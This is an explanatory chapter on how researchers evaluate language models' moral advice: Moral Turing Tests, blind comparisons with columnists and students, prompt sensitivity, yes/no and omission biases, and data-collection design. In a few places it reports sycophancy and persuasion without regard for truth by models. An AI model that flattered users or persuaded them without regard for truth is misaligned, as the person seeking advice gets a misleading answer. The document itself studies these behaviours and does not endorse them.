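# Evaluating Language Model Moral Advice Against Human and Crowd-Rated Judgments

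## What an evaluation of moral advice can set out to show

People now ask language models moral questions, such as whether to report a colleague who pads his expenses or how much care they owe a parent who was never kind to them. A language model is a computer program, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that produces text in reply to text. Developers build it by fitting it to a very large body of human writing. Moral advice is an answer to someone's question about what they ought to do, normally a verdict with reasons. "Ought" can also have a merely practical sense. *Beyond Verdicts*, a survey by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar of how researchers test the ethical competence of language models, uses the common-sense idea that a moral "ought" is one where failure could justify guilt or blame. Letting a sister lose her savings could justify guilt in a way that taking the slower road to work does not.

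Researchers who evaluate moral advice from language models collect answers from the models, and often from people as well, and then have them judged. A favourable result can mean different things depending on who judged the answers and what they were asked.

### One letter, two answers

Take an invented letter of the kind that people send to newspaper advice columns:

> Three years ago my friend Daniel told me in confidence that he had lost a job for taking money from the till. He paid it back, and I have had no reason to doubt him since. Now my sister is about to put most of her savings into a café that he will run. She doesn't know why he lost that job. Should I tell her?

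One possible reply is short and rather dry:

> Yes, I think you should tell her. She is about to risk most of what she has, and the man who will handle the money once stole from an employer. She needs to know that to decide for herself. Your promise to Daniel covered gossip, and it didn't oblige you to keep quiet while someone takes a serious risk without knowing the facts.

Another is kinder:

> That's a painful spot to be in, and you clearly care about them both a great deal. Yes, I would tell her. Secrets like this always come out, and you would feel dreadful if she heard it from somebody else. I would ring Daniel tonight and give him until Sunday to tell her himself. If he won't, I would see her before she signs anything and tell her only what he told you.

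The verdict, meaning the judgment that an answer reaches, is the same in both: the writer should tell the sister. The justification, meaning the reasons given for the verdict, differs considerably. The dry answer cites the size of the sister's stake, her claim to decide with the facts in hand, and the limits of a promise. It gives no weight to Daniel's three honest years, though many readers would think it should. The warm answer gives only two reasons, that the secret will get out anyway and that the writer will feel bad, and leaves out the sister's savings. The answers also differ in tone and practical usefulness. The warm answer includes a plan with a deadline, while someone who followed the dry one might blurt out the story at a bad time.

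These four features overlap somewhat. Giving Daniel the chance to speak first is a practical step, but it is also a way of being as loyal to him as the situation allows, so some of the moral thought in the warm answer is in its plan rather than its stated reasons. A reader who has to say which answer is "better" will probably respond to all four features at once, and nobody can tell from a single score how much each one mattered.

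### The vocabulary of measurement

Suppose researchers show both answers to 200 people and ask which is morally better. If the raters do not know whether a person or a model wrote each answer, their ratings are blind ratings, which are meant to keep their feelings about machines out of the result. If the raters are members of the public, usually paid online participants or users of a forum, their collected judgment is a crowd rating. Both kinds of rating measure perceived quality, which is how good raters think an answer is and can differ from how good it actually is.

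The same crowd might also judge the letter itself, and 130 of the 200 might think the writer should tell her sister. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. Someone building one could then use "tell her" as the ground truth for this item, which is the reference answer the benchmark treats as correct. Other benchmark builders take their reference answers from experts.

The term fits factual questions, such as whether a photograph contains a dog, better than it fits many moral ones. Informed, reasonable people often give different answers to moral questions, which philosophers call reasonable pluralism. Snoswell and colleagues argue that a benchmark often has no single correct answer to hold in such cases. The 70 people who would keep Daniel's secret, perhaps because they think he has paid his debt and that confidences should be kept, need not be mistaken. One alternative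 is to score a verdict for reasonableness by checking whether it falls within acceptable moral bounds. "Tell her" would pass, and "press Daniel to tell her, and otherwise stay out of it" might too, but "tell her, and warn the rest of the town" would not.

Inter-rater reliability is the degree to which different raters give the same item the same score. When ten people rate the warm answer's moral quality from 1 to 7, reliability on that item is high if nearly all of them choose 6 and low if their scores run from 2 to 7. Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures what it is meant to measure. A reliable measure can still lack construct validity. If all ten raters choose 6 because they like the sympathy in the opening line, for example, the "moral quality" scale has measured warmth.

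### The Moral Turing Test

Philosophers were considering how to test a machine's morality well before people could ask chatbots for moral advice. Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser made the best-known proposal in 2000, in "Prolegomena to any future artificial moral agent". They modelled it on Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950. Stahl's *Information, Ethics, and Computers* describes a game in which an observer holds a written conversation with a human and a computer and has a limited time to work out which is the computer. Turing offered the game as a substitute for the question of whether machines can think, which he considered too ill-defined to be worth discussing.

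Allen, Varner and Zinser saw a similar obstacle in ethics, where philosophers do not agree on the standards that a moral machine would have to meet. Their Moral Turing Test keeps Turing's arrangement but restricts the conversation to morality. The judge might put the café letter to both parties, question them about their replies, then say which one is the machine. The machine passes if, over many rounds, judges are right no more than half the time, as they would be by guessing. In the wording that Stahl quotes, "the machine is, on this criterion, a moral agent". The test is attractive because nobody has to settle the ethics first, so a judge who thinks promises are sacred and one who cares only about consequences can both take part.

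That version covers only talk, so Allen, Varner and Zinser sketched another. *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test* (Thomas and Hussain, 2023) summarises it as a shift from conversation to descriptions of actions. The judge reads pairs of descriptions, each with one morally significant action by a human and one by a machine, and nothing in the wording shows which is which. The judge must again pick out the machine, and the machine fails if judges do so more often than they would by chance.

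Whether a judge can tell a machine from a person is the wrong thing to measure when the difference is in the machine's favour. Suppose a person and a machine each find a hundred lost wallets. The machine returns every wallet with the cash still inside, and the person returns most of them. A judge with any experience of people would spot the machine quickly, and the machine would fail the test for being too honest. The same thing can happen in conversation if the machine's replies are more careful than people's usually are.

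Allen, Varner and Zinser's remedy was the comparative Moral Turing Test, in which the judge says whether one of two agents is less moral than the other, rather than trying to identify the machine. The machine passes if judges do not report it as the less moral one. Applied to advice, the machine passes if judges rate its moral answers at least as highly as a human's. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) applied the test this way in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, and describe it as the first such test of a language model.

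How much a pass is worth depends heavily on which human the model is compared with. In *Issues in robot ethics*, Gerdes and Øhrstrøm (2015) think that a machine that merely passes for human meets too low a standard, since people are fallible and most of us would want a machine adviser or a robot to be more dependable than we are. They interpret the comparative test as a search for the agent that is always more moral across a set of situations. This is much more demanding than the original wording, under which a model could pass by doing only as well as a distracted friend.

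On either reading, the judges apply their own moral standards. The test was deliberately designed without a definition of what makes one answer or action more moral than another, so it directly measures the judges' opinions. Whether its results also show that the machine is a moral agent is still disputed, with Thomas and Hussain among the critics and Bohn, in *The Moral Turing Test*, among the defenders.

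### Five claims about good advice

The claim that a model "gives good moral advice" could mean at least five things, each requiring a different kind of evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| People like the advice | Blind ratings of perceived quality, from people similar to those who would ask for it |
| It matches what people judge | The model's verdicts set beside a crowd's verdicts on the same cases |
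| Specialists find its reasons sound | Blind assessments of the justifications by people with training in ethics or in the relevant practice, plus a measure of how far they agree |
| It does its recipients good | Follow-up of people who received the advice, and of similar people who received other advice or none |
| The system has moral competence | Verdicts and reasons across many cases, including altered versions of the same case |

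The warm answer to the café letter would probably score well on liking, because it is friendly and gives the writer something to do. A moral philosopher might still mark its reasons down. "Secrets always come out" is a reason of prudence, which appeals to the writer's own interest. It would lose its force if the writer could be certain that nobody would ever find out, even though the sister's savings would be in just as much danger. The dry answer could easily give sound reasons and score poorly on liking. Aharoni and colleagues raise a sharper version of this worry. They suggest that a language model's output might fit the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's technical definition of bullshit, which is persuasion without regard for what is true. Ratings of how convincing or agreeable an answer is would not detect this.

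They would also fail to expose sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, including that they were right. If the letter had ended with "honestly, I would much rather keep out of it", a soothing reply that agreed might have pleased the reader more than either of these two.

Matching people's judgments is different from pleasing them. If the ground truth is "tell her", both answers score full marks, so comparing verdicts cannot distinguish the two answers. A coin toss that happened to give the same verdict would score full marks too. Comparing verdicts would also penalise a third answer that argued carefully for keeping Daniel's confidence, even if a panel of ethicists thought the argument was good. Specialists can find reasons sound without sharing the verdict, and under reasonable pluralism they will sometimes have to. They may also look for different things. A philosopher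 might ask whether the point about promises holds up, and a family counsellor might ask whether the person seeking advice has the nerve to follow it.

None of this determines how the advice affects the recipient. Suppose the writer follows the dry answer, tells her sister at a family dinner, and loses Daniel's friendship that evening, while the sister invests anyway. The reasons in the answer are no worse than they were. Suppose instead that the writer follows the warm answer, Daniel confesses by Sunday, and the sister invests half the sum and asks for a second signature on the account. The advice did good although its stated reasons were poor. A single case of either kind is weak evidence, because the sister might have heard about the till without any advice, so the evidence has to include people who received something else. Researchers must also decide whose welfare to count. The recipient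 is the person who wrote the letter, but the advice also affects her sister's money and Daniel's second chance, and a reply could leave the writer much happier at the expense of both.

Moral competence is the most ambitious of the five. It means reliably basing moral judgments on the relevant considerations across cases. Snoswell and colleagues divide it into an ability to understand moral concepts and reasons and an ability to shape one's behaviour accordingly. Thomas and Hussain point out that a person can have the first without the second, correctly calling it good to help others but never helping anyone. An adviser more obviously needs the understanding, since the user is the one who acts. But giving advice is also conduct, and a model could call flattery a fault when asked about it and still flatter the next user.

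The claim that a machine is competent at giving moral advice does not require it to be conscious. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm draw on the philosopher James Moor's distinction between explicit ethical agents, which can reason about ethics within a restricted domain, and full ethical agents, which also have consciousness and free will and can bear responsibility for their actions. The claim requires only that the machine be something like an explicit ethical agent.

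To test for it, researchers would have to change the letter and compare the answers. The sister might put in fifty pounds instead of most of her savings, or the theft might be a bag of sweets Daniel took when he was nine. The dry answer's main reason is that she needs the fact to judge a serious risk. That reason is much weaker in both versions, so an adviser who relied on it would soften or reverse the verdict. The warm answer's main reason applies to any secret, so an adviser who relied on it would recommend disclosure every time. Changing Daniel's name to Marcus should not affect either adviser's verdict. A single reply, however good, cannot show which of these patterns the adviser would follow.

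Even a long series of such variations would leave part of competence untested, because the writer of the letter has already picked out the confidence, the theft, the repayment, the savings and the sister's ignorance, and left out nearly everything else. Snoswell and colleagues call presenting a case this way, with its morally relevant features already picked out, moral packaging. They contrast it with moral sensitivity, the ability to pick out which facts of a case matter morally. A real message might run to four paragraphs about the lease, the coffee machine and what their mother thinks of Daniel, with the till mentioned only in a subordinate clause near the end. An adviser could handle every version of the five-sentence letter perfectly and still miss that clause.

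## Choosing the dilemmas and collecting the answers

Researchers evaluating moral advice have taken most of their cases from a few sources. These include letters to newspaper advice columns, psychologists' questionnaires, and posts from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and other users vote on who was in the wrong. Researchers also use trolley problems, philosophers' puzzles in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. More recently, they have begun using language models to write cases.

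These sources differ in realism and in how much someone has shaped the case before the model receives it. They also differ in contamination, the presence of test items in a model's training data. If a dilemma appears there many times, along with what people said about it, the model may repeat a verdict from that data. Its answer is then poor evidence of how it would handle a new question.

| Source | Realism | Risk of contamination | Packaging |
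|---|---|---|---|
| Advice columns | Real problems, though editors pick the interesting ones | High for older columns, which usually print the columnist's answer too | Fairly heavy, since writer and editor both cut |
| "Am I the Asshole" | Mostly real, with much of the detail left in | High, with votes and comments on the same page | Moderate, and often slanted towards the poster |
| Questionnaires | Low | Very high, because many papers reprint the same items | Heavy |
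| Trolley problems | Very low | Close to certain | Complete |
| Model-written scenarios | Varies, and tends to be tidy | Low for the wording, higher for the plot | Heavy, unless the researchers ask for clutter |

The Reddit posts look like the most realistic of these, but a model trained on the forum has already seen both the dilemmas and the commenters' judgments. Most posters also ask afterward whether they were wrong, while someone seeking advice wants to know what to do next. Researchers therefore have to find posts where the decision is still open or rewrite the others, and rewriting adds framing that wasn't in the original post.

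Researchers can count on the model having seen trolley problems before. In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025) told the model that it knew the Trolley Problem and asked whether to pull the lever, without describing the situation.

Scenarios that a model writes at the time of the test avoid this problem, and Snoswell and colleagues find them encouraging for that reason. But they reflect the writing model's own idea of a moral dilemma, and they tend to be rather alike when requested one at a time.

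### What 69 papers used

Snoswell and colleagues tallied researchers' choices in 69 papers from 2020 to 2025. In 66 papers (96%), the cases were static: every model got the same fixed set. These sets ranged from 8 medical vignettes to more than 97,000 trolley variants. Artificial dilemmas appeared in 37 papers (54%), staged everyday scenes in 24 (35%), and real-life cases in only 14 (20%). The shares add up to more than 100% because some papers used more than one kind of case.

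The scoring was just as uniform. All but one of the papers evaluated the models' verdicts, and 52 (75%) compared them with a ground truth. Only 33 (48%) required a justification, so about half of the papers provide no direct evidence about models' reasons. Three papers tested whether a model could recognise that it needed more information before answering, as a human adviser often would.

Nearly all of the papers packaged their cases. The only exception the survey names is a 2021 benchmark by Hendrycks and colleagues, in which a model plays text-based adventure games and must notice for itself when an action matters morally. Snoswell and colleagues compare packaging to doing 99% of the work for the model and testing it on the last 1%. They did not measure those percentages, but the café letter suggests that packaging does make the task easier.

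The count stops in mid-2025, when the field was doubling roughly every 14 months. About as many papers may therefore have been published since as were counted, and their methods could differ.

### Why one answer is too few

A language model writes a reply by repeatedly computing probabilities for the next word and drawing one, so the same prompt can produce different verdicts. Pfeffer and colleagues sent their trolley question to OpenAI's GPT-4o 1,000 times. The answer was "yes" 41.5% of the time and "no" 30.7%. Most of the remaining replies discussed the question without answering it, and 1.7% of all replies were refusals. A researcher who asked only once could have reported any of these as the model's view.

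Repeating a question accounts for this kind of chance but not for the effects of wording, which can be larger. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) re-examined an influential study that had tested language models on the Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas about a driverless car with failed brakes in which the respondent chooses which of two groups dies. From thousands of choices, researchers estimate nine preferences, such as sparing the young over the old. Oh and Demberg first reproduced almost exactly the published results for Llama 2, a small open model from Meta. When they then changed the labels on the two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", nearly all nine preferences reversed.

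Under the new labels, the model had almost always picked (B) or given no valid answer. Such responses should have shown no preferences, so Oh and Demberg checked how the original study had generated its dilemmas. Its program had not distributed the features evenly between the two cases. Among the dilemmas about numbers, for example, Case 1 spared the larger group 6,256 times and Case 2 did so 2,086 times. A model that always picked Case 1, regardless of content, would therefore have appeared to favor saving more lives. It would also have appeared to prefer pets to humans, since Case 1 usually spared the pets.

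Oh and Demberg then balanced the features and put 50,000 dilemmas to four open models in 16 formats. The formats differed mostly in trivial ways, such as the separator between the instruction and the scenarios, though one added an instruction never to begin a reply with "I". The most stable model, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, gave the same answer in all 16 formats for 12.6% of the dilemmas, and the other three did so for 1.3% or less.

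The 12.6% is better than it sounds. If each format had changed answers independently at the rate Oh and Demberg recorded, only about 2% would have stayed the same across all 16, so the changes must have been concentrated in certain dilemmas. This model's answer changed in 16% of comparisons on average when two groups differed only in species, and in 70% when they differed only in gender. Each comparison covered three formats, so random answers would have changed in 75%. The model seems to have had a fairly steady preference for humans over pets and almost none between men and women, which is not really a fault. A single run would have scored both on the same scale without showing which preference was steady.

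### Asking the question backwards

Oh and Demberg tested models that are now old and mostly small. Newer and larger models have shown a different weakness when researchers reverse the question. The news site 404 Media gives an example based on the research, in which you are on an important call and your roommate has a serious problem. The models tended to say "no" both when asked whether you leave the call to help and when asked whether you stay on the call rather than help.

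The first study in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) put 13 moral dilemmas and 9 collective action problems to 285 people from a representative US sample and to four language models (reported in Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*). The models were GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. The dilemmas included assisted suicide and whistleblowing. The collective action problems set a person's own interest against the group's, such as when deciding whether to save water in a drought.

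In the dilemmas, the models endorsed doing nothing more often than people did, whether or not acting meant breaking a moral rule. Psychologists call the tendency to favor inaction omission bias, and people have a milder form of it. In the collective action problems, the models also recommended the altruistic choice more often than people did.

A second study, with 474 new participants, used logically equivalent versions of the dilemmas to separate a preference for inaction from a preference for the word "no". The models showed both biases, while people's answers stayed comparatively stable. The third study found the same two biases in everyday dilemmas adapted from "Am I the Asshole", so the result does not depend on unusual dilemmas.

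The fourth study looked for the cause by comparing versions of Llama 3.1. The version that Meta had fine-tuned as a chatbot, training it further to give the kind of replies its makers and users wanted, had strong biases of both kinds. The version without that training did not, and neither did Centaur, which other researchers had fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. This evidence comes from one family of models. Maier told Dolan that asking people how good they find a model's responses is not enough to detect such biases. A rater who sees only the advice to stay on the call, or only the advice to leave it, may find it sensible, because the bias shows only when the two are compared.

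Two "no" answers can be consistent, however. An adviser who thinks either course is permissible could reasonably answer "no" to both "Should I tell her?" and "Should I keep quiet?" To rule this out, the question has to compare the two courses directly, as the roommate example does with "rather than".

Suppose a model recommends telling the sister in 40% of its answers when "yes" means telling her, and in 90% when "no" means telling her. The first question alone would suggest that the model leans towards secrecy, and the second that it is almost certain she should know. The average is 65%, a moderate lean towards telling. The difference, 0.40 minus 0.90, is −0.50, which measures the model's tendency to answer "no" on a scale from −1 to +1.

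Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, measured this bias in ten recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The study ran them in 23 configurations on twenty moral dilemmas, with 1.35 million requests in all. A model that said "no" to everything would score −1. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning had the largest bias, at −0.91, although that estimate rests on fewer usable answers than Huang had planned. Huang also swapped the order in which the prompt listed "yes" and "no", and so could split the figure into −0.70 for the word itself and −0.21 for its position. Letting the model reason at length before answering removed most of the bias.

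Reversing the question can also miss a bias. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, with reasoning turned off, scored only −0.08, which would pass most checks. When Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with the neutral labels A and B and balanced everything else, he found a pull of +0.42 towards the affirmative verdict, meaning that the model tended to endorse whichever proposition the question put to it. A bias against the word "yes" had presumably been cancelling this out. The direction of these biases also varies. Braun's *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found models leaning towards "no" whether it meant agreeing or disagreeing, while some of Huang's lean the other way, so researchers cannot correct for these biases by subtracting a fixed amount.

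Huang's remedy suits the study of advice particularly well. The model states its decision in its own words, and a second model records the choice. Huang's two judge models each found a definite choice in 97.5% of about 23,000 free-text answers, and they agreed with each other 99.3% of the time. They never read the same answer as committing to opposite courses. The models' decisions also correlated closely with their ratings on numerical scales (median correlation 0.87). People seeking advice rarely demand a one-word answer, so the biases found in yes/no tests may overstate the problem with ordinary replies. However, Huang used familiar dilemmas with fixed text, and a worried user's account of a problem can lean towards one answer in many other ways.

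### Who asks, in which language, and when

Irrelevant facts about the user can shift a model's judgment. Fourie, Ray and Manicom (2026), in *User identity conditions moral wrongness ratings in non-reasoning large language models*, held 12,000 short conversations with two small models, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. In each one, the user belonged to one of twenty professions, including judge, teacher, debt collector and casino pit boss, and first talked about work for four messages without expressing a moral opinion. The user then asked the model to rate from 0 to 100 how wrong one of ten acts was, such as killing, deceiving or breaking the law. They ran every combination of profession and act 30 times on each model.

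Killing stayed near the top of the scale for nearly everyone. GPT-4.1 mini's average rating for breaking the law varied by 36.2 points between the most lenient and harshest professions, and Gemini's varied by 21.7. Repossession agents and debt collectors got harsher ratings than average, and community organisers got milder ones.

The models were rating the act in general, so the user's profession did not justify a different rating, although a profession can change what someone ought to do. A doctor who hears a secret, for example, has duties that a neighbour lacks. The experiment does not show whether the models were responding to the user's identity or to four messages about debts and contracts. Fourie and colleagues had no neutral condition, because in pilot runs the models attributed some profession to the user even after a generic opening. The models also gave only a number, which is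 very different from advice, and both answered without reasoning first.

The evidence on language is weaker. Powdthavee (2026, *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*) reviews earlier work in which models reversed their preferences between languages, and tests one explanation for such differences. People who live with corrupt or unreliable institutions may talk about bribery and tax evasion differently, and models may learn this from their language. Six models rated dilemmas in nine languages, from Danish to Bengali. When the prompts named the institutions openly, about 48,000 ratings showed no effect.

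A second study hid the institutional side of the story. Ratings then varied more between languages than they did for purely personal dilemmas (p = .007), but Powdthavee's preregistered main comparison was not significant (p = .086). The differences were also small, with average ratings of a single ambiguous dilemma varying between languages by at most about a third of a point on a five-point scale. An evaluation in English is therefore not enough to establish the quality of advice in Hindi, though these results give no reason to expect a large difference.

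Researchers have made more dramatic claims about changes between model versions. Pfeffer and colleagues put their questions to GPT-4o and to o1-mini, a model OpenAI released a few months later and designed to reason before replying. The newer model said "yes" to pulling the lever in 99.2% of requests, compared with 41.5% for GPT-4o. In the footbridge version, where the only way to save the five is to push a large man into the trolley's path, "yes" answers rose from 0% with GPT-4o to 40.1% with o1-mini. Pfeffer and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT's advice had become more utilitarian, meaning more inclined to favour whatever saves the most lives.

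In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) repeated the test with four models and four wordings. GPT-4o answered "yes" to the original trolley prompt in 14% of requests, and in most of the others it refused or gave no clear answer. The "yes" rate rose to 100% when the prompt described the situation instead of naming it, and to 99% when it asked whether pulling the lever was morally permissible. So the apparent change of moral outlook between the two versions mostly reflected how willing they were to answer one odd prompt. Some of the difference remained on the footbridge dilemma. GPT-4o never recommended pushing the man under any wording, while the reasoning models o3-mini and o3 did so in 71% and 43% of requests once the prompt described the scene.

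Himmelreich attributes the refusals to the phrase "Should I", which he thinks triggers the model's safety training. That explanation doesn't fit very well, because the version with the full description kept the phrase and got no refusals. The "permissible" wording also asks a different question, since an act can be permissible without being what one should do. This may be why the small model GPT-4o mini went from 0% to 92% on the footbridge when the prompt changed from describing the scene and asking "Should I" to asking about permissibility.

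Himmelreich also found by accident that a model's behaviour can change while its version number stays the same. He ran the original trolley prompt on GPT-4o on 5 March 2026 and got 30% "yes". Nine days later, he ran the same prompt on the same dated version and got 14%, a difference too large to attribute to chance. OpenAI may have changed a safety filter or some other part of the system around the model, but he could not tell because he had not saved the code that OpenAI returns with each answer to identify the configuration used.

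### A worked collection plan

Suppose a team wants to compare two models' advice on everyday problems with advice from humans. The following plan would cost little compared with the human raters the team will need later.

| Element | Choice |
|---|---|
| Cases | 60 letters and posts: 45 published after both models' training cutoffs, 15 older |
| Wordings | The original and 2 paraphrases |
| Direction | Each wording asked both ways round |
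| Repeats | 5 fresh conversations for each form of the question |
| Sessions | 2, at least two weeks apart |
| Total | 60 × 3 × 2 × 5 × 2 = 3,600 answers per model |

A model's training cutoff is the date of the newest text used to train it. The team should test each model on cases published before and after its cutoff, with web search off so that it can't find the forum threads. To check for contamination, they should compare the results on old and new cases. If a model matches the published human verdicts far more often on the old ones, it may have memorized the verdicts. Older letters might also just be easier, so the team should match old and new cases by subject. They should keep each letter at full length, including the irrelevant parts, to avoid adding their own framing to the writer's.

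One person writes the paraphrases and another confirms that the facts have not changed. The reversed question names both courses of action, so that "Should I tell her rather than keep quiet?" becomes "Should I keep quiet rather than tell her?" Models reply in free text and give reasons. A second model records the verdict of each reply, with "no clear verdict" and "refused" as separate categories, and two people check a few hundred of the recorded verdicts by hand. They should concentrate on the borderline replies, because in Huang's data the two judge models disagreed only over whether an answer gave a verdict.

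For *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, researchers typed published dilemmas into the chatbots' ordinary websites and, when a model declined to answer, asked it to choose one of the options. This yields a complete set of verdicts, but a user might have stopped at the refusal, so refusals also count as results. Using the websites reproduces what users see but doesn't show the settings, which a team can fix and record by sending requests through the developer's programming interface.

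For each answer, the team saves the full prompt, the exact model version, the date and time, any configuration code, and the amount of reasoning the model did. That amount can differ from what the team requested. Huang found that Claude Sonnet 4.6, set to low effort, did no reasoning on 96.5% of requests. For 15 of the letters, the team could also add a line about the writer's profession, or have a translator put the letter into a second language, and compare the verdicts with those on the original letters.

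The café letter would then have 60 answers from each model, 30 for each direction of the question. If 55 of the 60 recommend telling the sister, the model's verdict is fairly settled. If 28 of 30 recommend it when the question is asked in one direction but only 11 of 30 do in the other, the model has no settled verdict to compare with a human's, however good each reply looks by itself. Raters cannot read 3,600 letters of advice, so the team picks one answer per case by a random draw fixed in advance. Picking the best answer would compare the best of the model's 60 with a person's only one. Collecting more answers per case would not make up for having too few cases, because all the answers to a case concern the same dilemma.

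## Comparing model advice with human advice blind

A blind comparison needs a model answer and a human answer to each letter, and raters who do not know which is which. Howe, Fay and colleagues (2023) ran an early comparison of this kind in *ChatGPT's advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists*. They took five questions from each of ten advice columns, put them to GPT-4, the OpenAI model then behind ChatGPT, and kept its first replies. About 400 online participants each read one question with both answers and chose which answer was better, more balanced, more complete, more empathetic and more helpful. ChatGPT beat the columnists on all five counts, although 77% of the participants still wanted a human to answer any question of their own.

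Later studies keep this design but change the human adviser, how raters respond, or the questions they answer. Any of these changes can alter what a win for the model means.

### Picking the human adviser

The café letter could go to a newspaper columnist, a family counsellor, a stranger filling in a survey or the writer's oldest friend. The friend knows Daniel and the sister, and can ring back with a question. The columnist has time and experience but also has to entertain thousands of other readers. The stranger gets a few dollars and has no reason to care what happens to the café. Researchers tend to use columnists, students and survey participants, whose answers are easy to collect. Chatbots probably replace friends most often, but none of the studies below includes advice from a friend.

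Which human answer the researchers choose from the group also affects the comparison. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) compared GPT-4o and GPT-5 with two human comments on each of 50 Reddit posts about well-being, a subject close to moral advice. One was the top-rated comment and the other was at the 90th percentile. Expert raters put the top comment above the other on every dimension, and put both models above the top comment. A randomly chosen comment would presumably have made the models look even better.

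The model and the humans should also be doing the same task. In *Mind Companion* (2026), experts who did not know the sources compared GPT-5.2's replies with what human therapists had said to their clients. Their average ratings for overall quality were 5.30 for GPT-5.2 and 3.52 for the therapists. But a therapist in the middle of a session can say very little in one reply, because they can add more a minute later. A rater who sees only that reply may mark it down for being too brief.

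Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, found that the choice of task can account for much of an apparent gap between models and humans. An earlier benchmark had scored models' written analyses of moral dilemmas against rubrics, or lists of criteria, written by philosophers. On 100 of the cases, GPT-5.4's analyses scored 68.2%. When Zhu and Lazar asked the model to write the rubrics instead, they covered 88.0% of the content of the philosophers' rubrics. An automated judge did the scoring, so this was not a blind comparison by human raters. A list of criteria also almost inevitably covers more ground than an essay, and even Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, reached 81.2% on the rubric-writing task.

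### Matching the answers and hiding their source

In the first survey by Howe and colleagues, ChatGPT's answers averaged 281 words and the columnists' averaged 142. A longer answer can look more thorough without being wiser. For a second survey, they told ChatGPT to use fewer words than the columnist had, and its answers averaged 143. Another 400 or so participants still preferred ChatGPT on all five questions, so length does not fully explain the preference.

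Matching the length of answers has a drawback, however. A model under a word limit is not giving the answer its users normally see, and Howe and colleagues regard choosing a suitable length as part of the adviser's task. A team with enough resources should test the model both with and without the limit. Matching format involves a similar tradeoff, because headings and bullet points would reveal most chatbots but may also make a plan easier for users to follow.

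Researchers also remove phrases such as "I am a chatbot" and randomise which answer comes first. They then need to check whether the blinding worked. They can ask raters afterwards who they think wrote the answers, without mentioning machines, or tell them that one answer came from a computer and ask which. Howe and colleagues did the latter, and participants were right 54% of the time in the first survey and 49% in the second, which is close to chance.

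Raters in *When AI Gives Advice* spotted the models' answers much more easily and still preferred them. This makes the preference harder to dismiss, because suspecting that a model wrote an answer usually counts against it. In *A moral Turing test*, a set of experiments listed by Google DeepMind, people agreed less with a justification when they believed a machine had written it, whether or not one had. This bias can also hurt human advisers. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) used live human advisers, and only 64% of the people advised by a human believed they had been talking to one.

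### Scores or forced choices

In absolute rating, raters give each answer its own score, for instance from 1 to 7. In forced choice, they see both answers and have to pick one. Suppose 200 people read the two replies to the café letter and all find the warm reply slightly better. Forced choice would give 200 to 0, while the average scores might be 5.2 and 5.0.

Forced choice, where raters must pick the better of two answers, detects small differences well because it doesn't matter how generously each rater scores. But the result doesn't show how much better the chosen answer is, or whether either answer is good. Absolute scores do measure how good each answer is, but they are noisier, and differences in how raters use the scale can hide a small real difference. Some researchers add a "no preference" option to forced choice so that indifferent raters don't have to pick at random.

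Researchers can use the Bradley–Terry model to place several advisers on a single scale, based on raters' choices between them. The model gives each adviser a strength, and the chance that a rater prefers an adviser of strength a to one of strength b is 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)). *Discerning What Matters* (2025) applied this to five questions about moral reasoning, with the strength of the human answers set at zero. On the question about combining reasons into a clear moral conclusion, only one model, Llama 3.3, did significantly better than the humans. Its strength was 0.20, which is a narrow lead even though it was significant, since raters would choose the model's answer over the human one about 55 times in 100.

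### Fixing the question

When raters are asked "Which answer is better?", each has to decide what counts as better. More specific questions can produce different winners from the same pair of answers. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) had raters rank answers twice, first by which advice the seeker would most want now, with an emphasis on comfort and validation, and then by which would help the seeker make progress, even if it was less comforting. For the café letter, a reply that told the writer to stop worrying and stay out of it might come first in one ranking and last in the other.

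Neither ranking records which answer the raters preferred, and the second is only a prediction of what would help. A team that wants to know whether the reasons are good has to ask about them. It also has to state its main question before collecting data, because ten questions give ten chances to find a difference. Howe and colleagues preregistered their surveys, meaning they published a plan in advance.

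### GPT-4 against philosophy students

Aharoni and colleagues started with ten short descriptions of people behaving badly. Five acts were moral transgressions, such as robbing a passer-by at gunpoint or shooting a dog, and five broke only a social convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. The researchers asked 68 undergraduates in an introductory philosophy course to explain in a few sentences why each act was or was not wrong. Two trained raters then picked the best student answer for each act, based partly on how much they agreed with it.

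Aharoni and colleagues gave GPT-4 the same request and kept its first answer each time, so the selection favoured the students. GPT-4's original answers were much longer than the students', so the researchers limited them to 600 characters. They still averaged 405 characters, compared with 324 for the students' answers. The researchers also corrected grammar in both sets and deleted "In my opinion" from the start of almost every GPT-4 answer.

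On the robbery, the winning student wrote that the man had hurt an innocent person whether or not he fired, and that his intentions were bad from the start. GPT-4 cited the threat to the victim's life and the victim's right to safety and autonomy, and said that spending the money on drugs would feed a cycle of addiction. Both answers called the act wrong, as nearly everyone would, so raters had little to compare except the justifications and how well each was expressed.

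The analysis covers 286 American adults (the abstract gives 299) from a sample chosen to reflect the country's mix of age, gender and ethnicity. Each read all ten pairs without being told that a machine was involved. For every pair, they answered ten questions, including which response they agreed with more and which responder was more virtuous, and they could always choose "no preference". A choice for GPT-4 counted as −1, a choice for the student as +1 and no preference as 0, so a rater's total for each question across the ten pairs could range from −10 to +10.

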